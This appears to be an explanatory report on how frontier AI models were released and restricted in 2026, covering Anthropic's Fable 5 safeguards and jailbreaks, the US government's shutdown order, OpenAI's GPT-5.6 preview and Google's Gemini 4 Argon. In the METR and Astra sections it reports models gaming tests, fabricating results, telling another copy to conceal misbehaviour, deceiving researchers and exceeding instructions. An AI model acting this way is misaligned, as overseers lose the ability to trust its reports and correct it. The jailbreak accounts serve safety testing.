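A request to debug a web page should reach Fable 5 as normal. Tasks such as looking for software flaws are more difficult because they help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic wanted to let customers find flaws that other tools could already find, but it blocked a large share of these requests as a safety margin. A Glasswing partner who asks Mythos 5 for a browser exploit gets an answer from the full model because Anthropic has vetted the partner. The company also planned a program for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cyber ones.

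In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. That figure covers all customers, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or exploits. It could be far lower for biologists or security testers.

One of the safeguards limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and at first customers got no notice when it took effect. Anthropic added the limit because it worried about helping rival developers build dangerous systems faster. It had described the limit in the system card, but researchers and developers still accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Within two days Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus. The change matters because a customer who doesn't know about a limit may mistake a deliberately worse answer for the model's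 best.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both versions for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and acknowledged that the policy would put it at some disadvantage with customers.

### Tests of the safeguards

Anthropic announced that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of the blocked cyber tasks at once. This is less impressive given the system card, which explains that the 1,000 hours are Anthropic's estimate for about 100,000 attempts in a public contest against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Participants found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. All 2,000 attempts in a private contest on Fable 5 failed. Contestants had no API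 access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so real attackers would have had more options.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the final safeguards. The firm got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite those safeguards, but the method didn't work on other tasks.

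In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. These results narrowly met that expectation. The safeguards were still much better than earlier ones. Anthropic tested them with an automated attacker on a series of short cyber tasks. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

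### Broad blocks and limited capacity

Anthropic achieved this partly by blocking a lot of harmless work. It wrote in the launch announcement that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Most biology and chemistry questions therefore went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

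The company was also more careful about biology than its written policy required. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping experts develop new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, three specialist and three generalist biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used the model to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the generalists produced better plans than all three specialists. If the model can make up for missing expertise in defensive work, it might also do so in weapons development.

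Broad blocks are a reasonable way to release a model early. A customer whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic can't take back a dangerous answer. But the blocks hindered biologists and security staff most, and they were among the people with the most to gain from the model.

Access to Fable 5 also depended on computing power. API customers had full access from the first day, but Anthropic included the model in subscription plans only until June 22. From June 23, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity to include it again. Anthropic gave capacity, not safety, as the reason. The limits lend some support to the suspicion that the company was also short of computing power in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview to a few partners.

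### The order of June 12

The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and the company called Trump administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

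An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence, whether the person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

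Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised two Democratic presidents, told Scientific American (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*) that the administration had used export controls as a legal tool, but that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

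### How serious the jailbreak was

Both sides agreed that the jailbreak existed. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Officials believed the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had seen only a few minor, already known flaws. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

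If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot at stake, but others who knew the details agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

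Nolan also relayed a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

### The government's case and its critics

The administration complained about Anthropic's attitude as well as the flaw. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June executive order on voluntary review of new models.

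People close to Anthropic disputed much of this. One denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Another said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a side to defend, so it is hard to know how cooperative Anthropic was that Friday.

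Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the rules didn't require them to.

Anthropic's own warnings are a fairly good argument for intervening. The company had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. When a major partner got past those safeguards within two days, officials had reason to want Fable 5 off the market until someone knew how serious the problem was. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, but a developer isn't a neutral judge of its own product. A voluntary pause of a few days would also have harmed the company much less than what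 followed.

But the order went much further than such a pause. It also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted that version's cyber safeguards for vetted defenders, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to it. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models, but the restriction applied to every foreign national, including those who defend the networks of US allies.

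Defenders objected most loudly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. Cybersecurity experts also warned that developers might now remove abilities that defenders rely on, for fear of being punished for them. Moussouris thought that no fix could stop what Amazon had found without making the model less useful for defence.

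Few of the people involved thought the government should have no say. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open legal process, but objected that this order was neither fair nor open. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who now heads CSET, wanted a technically capable agency that works closely with developers. She told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

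### The return

On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers.

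To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and customers regained access on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

CAISI's opinion of the original safeguards is awkward for the government, because Kessler later told the House committee that CAISI was the office that assessed such risks. If its researchers thought those safeguards were strong, it is harder to see why the model had to be withdrawn within hours. But the only account of their opinion here is Anthropic's.

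The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. By Anthropic's account, it blocked more useful work to stop something that had never been dangerous. The company also accepted closer supervision, promising to give the government early access to stronger models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government tests.

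On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Fortune (2026) described the outcome as a return to the earlier status quo, which was too generous for Mythos 5. Under new limits, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and after that they had to buy credits.

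The dispute had been hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0, so Amazon's finding would score 0 if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon's involvement makes the scale more credible.

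### Sixty-three days from restriction to release

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company had changed course since April because its safeguards had improved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people developing the safeguards.

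Anthropic also didn't release everything it had withheld in April. When a customer asked Fable 5 for an exploit, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so the public got the model's general skills while the most dangerous cyber skills stayed with vetted partners. But anyone with a good enough jailbreak could reach those skills in June, whereas in April the public had no access to a model of this class.

There are also reasons to suspect that Anthropic relaxed its standards. A week before the launch, the company had said that it didn't yet have robust enough safeguards. British testers hadn't finished their work. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier, which gave it a strong incentive to have its best model on sale.

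The evidence fits improved safeguards better than lower standards, mainly because Anthropic released the model early with safeguards that erred toward blocking too much. Amazon's jailbreak does little to weaken this interpretation if it unlocked only routine defensive work. But without a measurable standard from April, nobody can show that Anthropic's standards stayed the same. The 63-day figure is also slightly misleading, because the public had the model for only three days before it was withdrawn. Lasting access began on July 1, 85 days after the April announcement.

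### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the broad blocks as its classifiers improved, as would be expected if the blocks were a temporary measure. On August 7 it announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

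Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how often the classifier missed it. Outsiders could therefore see what customers had gained, but could not tell whether the protection was as good as before.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic also offered businesses new safeguards that it considered equivalent to keeping none of their data, but that still let Anthropic police misuse. Both changes responded to customer complaints. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to reduce them, whether or not its classifiers had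 become more accurate.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but other results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The tests that measured this cover many topics besides cyberattacks, so they don't show that the cyber classifiers had weakened.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. As before, the two are a single model with different safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the Mythos version.

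## GPT-5.6: a limited preview at the US government's request

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, but only to about 20 companies, because the Trump administration had asked it to limit the initial release. Everyone else got them 13 days later, on July 9. Earlier in June, the government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. With GPT-5.6, officials stepped in before the launch, and OpenAI agreed to delay the broad release.

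### The executive order of June 2

On his first day in office, President Trump scrapped a Biden-era rule that had required AI developers to send their safety tests to officials (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). By May 2026 he had a new order on advanced models ready to sign, but he cancelled the signing on May 21, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to PBS. The draft would have let companies share their models with the government 14 to 90 days before release (techyes, *Trump ai executive order*, 2026). Trump signed a version with a shorter review period on June 2.

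The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the partners who get the model early.

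In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The public usually gets a model only after those partners do, so the full delay before public release can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

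The order's review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify for it. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, run the review. The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

CAISI already had its own testing system, which began under the Biden administration. Major developers had signed voluntary agreements to let it test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such reviews in May 2026. CAISI did the extra testing of GPT-5.6 because the new process didn't exist yet.

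The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the government keeps its other legal powers, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic. A developer could therefore decline a review without breaking any rule and still have its model taken off the market.

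### From the preview to general release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it with the White House in early June. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. Altman spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the preview began (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)).

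GPT-5.6 consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* noted that the limits applied to all three, although OpenAI said only Sol was stronger than its earlier models.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It told Fortune that it sent names and officials gave feedback. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. His version is probably closer to the truth, because he had less reason to be diplomatic inside the company. The Next Web (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first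 frontier model that an American company had launched under a government-managed access list.

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch after more tests and meetings. OpenAI announced the launch date that night. A White House official denied that the administration had given any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

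Both accounts could be literally true. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but the company waited until officials were satisfied. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Other critics told Fortune that a system without published criteria or appeals lets the government favour some companies over others. A company that disagreed with the limits on GPT-5.6 would have had no formal decision to challenge.

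The general release came 13 days after the preview and about six weeks after OpenAI first briefed the government. Some outsiders had the model even earlier. On release day, Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the start-up MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). Another tester, Theo Browne, wrote that he had lost access for a while, so the government's limits may have cut off people who were already using the model.

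### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on Firefox and Chromium (the open-source software behind Google's Chrome), Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI treated all three models as "High", a lower level, for both cyber risk and biological and chemical risk. It judged in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced those risks, so its own assessment gave it no reason to keep the models from the public on June 26.

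OpenAI nevertheless gave a safety reason for a gradual release. It wrote that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that it had chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because of "that uncertainty" and the model's large jump in ability. This reason is sensible, since Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour only after its staff began using the model. But uncertainty doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped at 20 customers, since, according to Axios, that limit surprised the company.

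OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It didn't want government approval to become the "long-term default", because it thought this would keep the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the preview as a short-term step because it thought this was the best path to a broad release within weeks, and said it was working with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

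OpenAI argued for broad access partly because Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI's browser tests support this, but it also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of this kind of skill, so officials had a reasonable case for examining Sol more closely.

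The case for withholding GPT-5.6 from the public was weaker by the end of the hold. Fable 5, a rival model that some testers considered stronger, returned to general sale on July 1 with safeguards that blocked many cyber requests. For the last eight days of the hold, anyone could buy Fable 5, while the government's limits still kept the public from using GPT-5.6.

### Tests and changes during the 13 days

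OpenAI had done much of its safeguard testing before the preview. It had searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That figure doesn't show how well the safeguards worked, and testers at the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for the model's cyber capabilities within hours.

OpenAI planned to use the preview to run two more weeks of attacks by human testers and to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of ordinary work. When a classifier flagged a risky answer, the system could pause while a larger model reviewed the conversation. A false alarm could therefore delay a customer's work even if the answer eventually came through. Twenty companies could find some of these problems, but they could hardly represent the millions of people who would use the models after July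 9.

CAISI ran its additional tests during the same period, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Neither he nor the White House gave details in Axios' reports. The changes probably affected the safeguards more than the model itself, because outside testers had received the final model before the preview.

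As a result, less is publicly known about GPT-5.6 than about Fable 5. Anthropic named the new classifier it had added during the suspension and reported how often it blocked the technique that had worried officials. Altman's "many changes" could include an important repair or many small adjustments.

### The model that cheated on its tests

One of those outside testers was METR, the non-profit that had complained of having too little time with o3 in 2025. It published its findings on June 26, the first day of the preview. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time (Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

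Sol often cheated on the tasks. In one case, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same software setup. It cautioned that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

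The cheating made the time horizon almost impossible to estimate, because the result depended on how METR counted it.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it, and from the general trend in AI progress that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

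OpenAI disclosed similar behaviour in its system card, describing cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tasks, although this was still rare.

METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. But in some of the incidents, the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if a future model appeared to behave much better, it might only have learned to avoid detection.

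METR's independence was also limited. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. It asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The government's hold was about cyberattacks, and nobody has reported that the extra 13 days reduced the cheating. But the finding matters for the federal review, because officials planned to decide which models to cover by whether their test scores crossed a threshold. If a model cheats as often as Sol did, its score could fall on either side of the threshold depending on how the testers treat the cheating.

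### A written framework that stayed secret

At the end of July, it was still unclear how the new review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It invited AI companies to a meeting on August 4 to discuss the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

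By September, large companies had read the framework, but most open-source developers had not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. A developer that knows the rules can prepare for them during training, so keeping them secret helps the companies that are already ahead.

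The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a set of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But these reasons don't apply to the length of a review, the grounds for a delay or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

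In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch errors. The public therefore can't use the written federal standards to judge a release. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the NSA's assessments, and that the government's standards agency publish criteria for partners.

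The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which later models went through the review and how long it took. Anthropic had promised the government early access to its stronger models as part of the deal over Fable 5, and Google had its agreement with CAISI, so officials probably tested new models from both companies.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first the company rated Critical for cyber risk. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing once it determined the model might reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On September 3 it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its trusted access program, Daybreak Access, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days". It restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

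OpenAI planned a shorter preview for Astra than GPT-5.6 had received, even though it considered Astra more dangerous. Most of the delay came before the preview, and the most dangerous functions stayed restricted afterwards, so the shorter preview isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

### What OpenAI's agreement shows

The 13-day delay is very weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes safety. A delay is evidence of a company's priorities only if a less careful company would have acted differently, and almost any developer would have agreed to the government's request in June 2026. Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI could expect to lose much more by refusing than by waiting a few weeks.

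For the same reason, OpenAI's cooperation doesn't show that it was more responsible than Anthropic, which officials accused of refusing to withdraw Fable 5. Officials asked OpenAI to limit a product it hadn't launched, but asked Anthropic to withdraw one from paying customers within 90 minutes. Anthropic's warnings had also contributed to the pressure on OpenAI. David Sacks, the White House adviser, complained that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried" about Mythos. How quickly a developer releases a model can therefore depend on what a competitor has told the government about its own model.

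OpenAI's objection to the process is also weak evidence. The company had a commercial interest in selling GPT-5.6 sooner, but many security experts who weren't selling OpenAI's products had made the same argument about defenders when the government restricted Fable 5.

The steps OpenAI took without a known government request are more informative. OpenAI let METR read the model's private reasoning, told METR about incidents inside the company, and published unflattering results in its system card. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model to make that reasoning look better. Such training would have taught the model to hide its intentions. A company that only wanted officials' approval for a launch could have skipped much of this.

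The slower release of GPT-6 Astra might be stronger evidence, since OpenAI appears to have chosen the slower pace. But the secret framework was complete by then, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have had to wait anyway.

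## Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra: a phased launch and a cancelled one

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Google each held back a new flagship model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the decision on September 28. Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave it only to a group of cyber defenders. Google opened Argon to the public after 13 days.

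| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's stated reason | More testing, and a head start for defenders | Deception, and acting beyond its instructions |
| Use by the developer's staff | For some weeks before the announcement | In internal tests, with any wider use unclear |
| Public access | October 13 | None |
| Next flagship release | None by mid-October | GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

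### The Fairwind Program

Google built Argon for long tasks in software engineering, finance, law and cybersecurity, and said the model beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary review. The company planned to widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

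The defenders belonged to Google's Fairwind Program, a trusted access program that had opened on September 2. Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access would give defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers had the same abilities. The program gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. It had more than 650 partners at its launch, over three times as many as Project Glasswing had in June. Mills described Argon's first users as a small group, so probably only some of these partners had access to the model.

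An organisation must pass a background check on its security history and ethical record to join, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. It applies through its Google Cloud account team, so the program also brings customers to Google's cloud business. A partner may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.) It must track its employees' use of the model and can't share or resell access. Each employee must sign in individually, with a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't steal.

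These rules address a weakness in Project Glasswing, where outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the first day. Under Google's rules, a stolen password would be less useful, and a partner that tracks each employee's use should notice an intruder sooner. The rules matter because Google lets partners do dual-use work, including simulated attacks and malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research. Google can't judge the purpose of such work from the request alone, so it relies on knowing who is asking.

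### What the 13 days could achieve

On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model. It is unclear what Google had learned from its extra tests by then, or whether it had changed the model or its safeguards.

Thirteen days is a very short head start for defenders. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. Google partly addressed this problem by also giving Fairwind partners CodeMender, a tool that uses a Gemini model to find flaws, check that they are real and write fixes. Flynn, who was promoting the product, claimed that it could produce ready-to-use patches in minutes, while manual repairs took weeks. If so, defenders could do much more in 13 days than Anthropic's partners could have done in April, but somebody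 still has to review and install each patch.

The partners had already been working for four weeks with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model that Google had specialised for security work, when Google announced Argon. They therefore had a head start of about six weeks with Google's cyber tools, including less than two weeks with Argon itself.

Google took part in the federal review, but the government's rules for it were secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Google chose the 13-day hold or waited until officials were satisfied. The hold was exactly as long as GPT-5.6's limited preview in the summer, which OpenAI had accepted at the government's request, though that may be a coincidence.

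The staged launch was still a change for Google. In March 2025 it had let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview three weeks before it published a safety report. But by September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models with strong hacking skills to selected users first, so Google was following common practice. A company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. The detailed entry conditions are better evidence of care than the length of the hold, because Google could have invited a few large customers without imposing such strict rules.

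### The longer wait before Argon

The public had already waited much longer than those 13 days for a new top model from Google. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's next major model would come out in June. Most people expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never appeared. Argon arrived three months after the end of June, and nearly a year after Gemini 3, the previous flagship generation.

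Axios reported in July that poor morale among Google DeepMind's staff was part of the reason for the delay. Mills mentioned no safety problem with the missing model. Bloomberg later reported that some employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests, but Google called that inaccurate. If those employees were right, Google may also have needed the time to make its models competitive.

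During the gap, Google kept releasing smaller and cheaper Flash models. This is consistent with caution, since a careful developer might well sell its small models while holding back its largest. But Pichai had publicly given a June date, so Google evidently meant to release the model then. Missing that date fits internal trouble better than a deliberate safety hold.

A company can get credit for caution when its product is simply late. A ranking of developers in 2026 by the time between their flagship models would probably have placed Google among the most cautious. Mills suggested that people might judge Google's delay less harshly because of the debate over AI safety. Google's decision to keep LaMDA from the public could be misread in the same way, since it was partly meant to protect the reputation of the company's search engine.

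Google's staff also had Argon before the public did. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini products at Google DeepMind, said employees had tested it "in recent weeks" and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. Counted from that internal use, the public's wait was several weeks longer than 13 days.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on September 28 that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

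OpenAI's researchers found these problems in internal testing, when the company already had a launch in mind. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised the *Journal*'s report that the model had failed to follow instructions and had tried to deceive the researchers. These faults were more serious because the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. A user who hands over a whole project without checking each step has to rely on the model's account of what it did, and may miss a false report.

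Only 25 days earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. Its evidence included a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The cancellation shows that a perfect score for one version can be a poor guide to the next, even within the same series. OpenAI had drawn a similar lesson in 2025, when a routine update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

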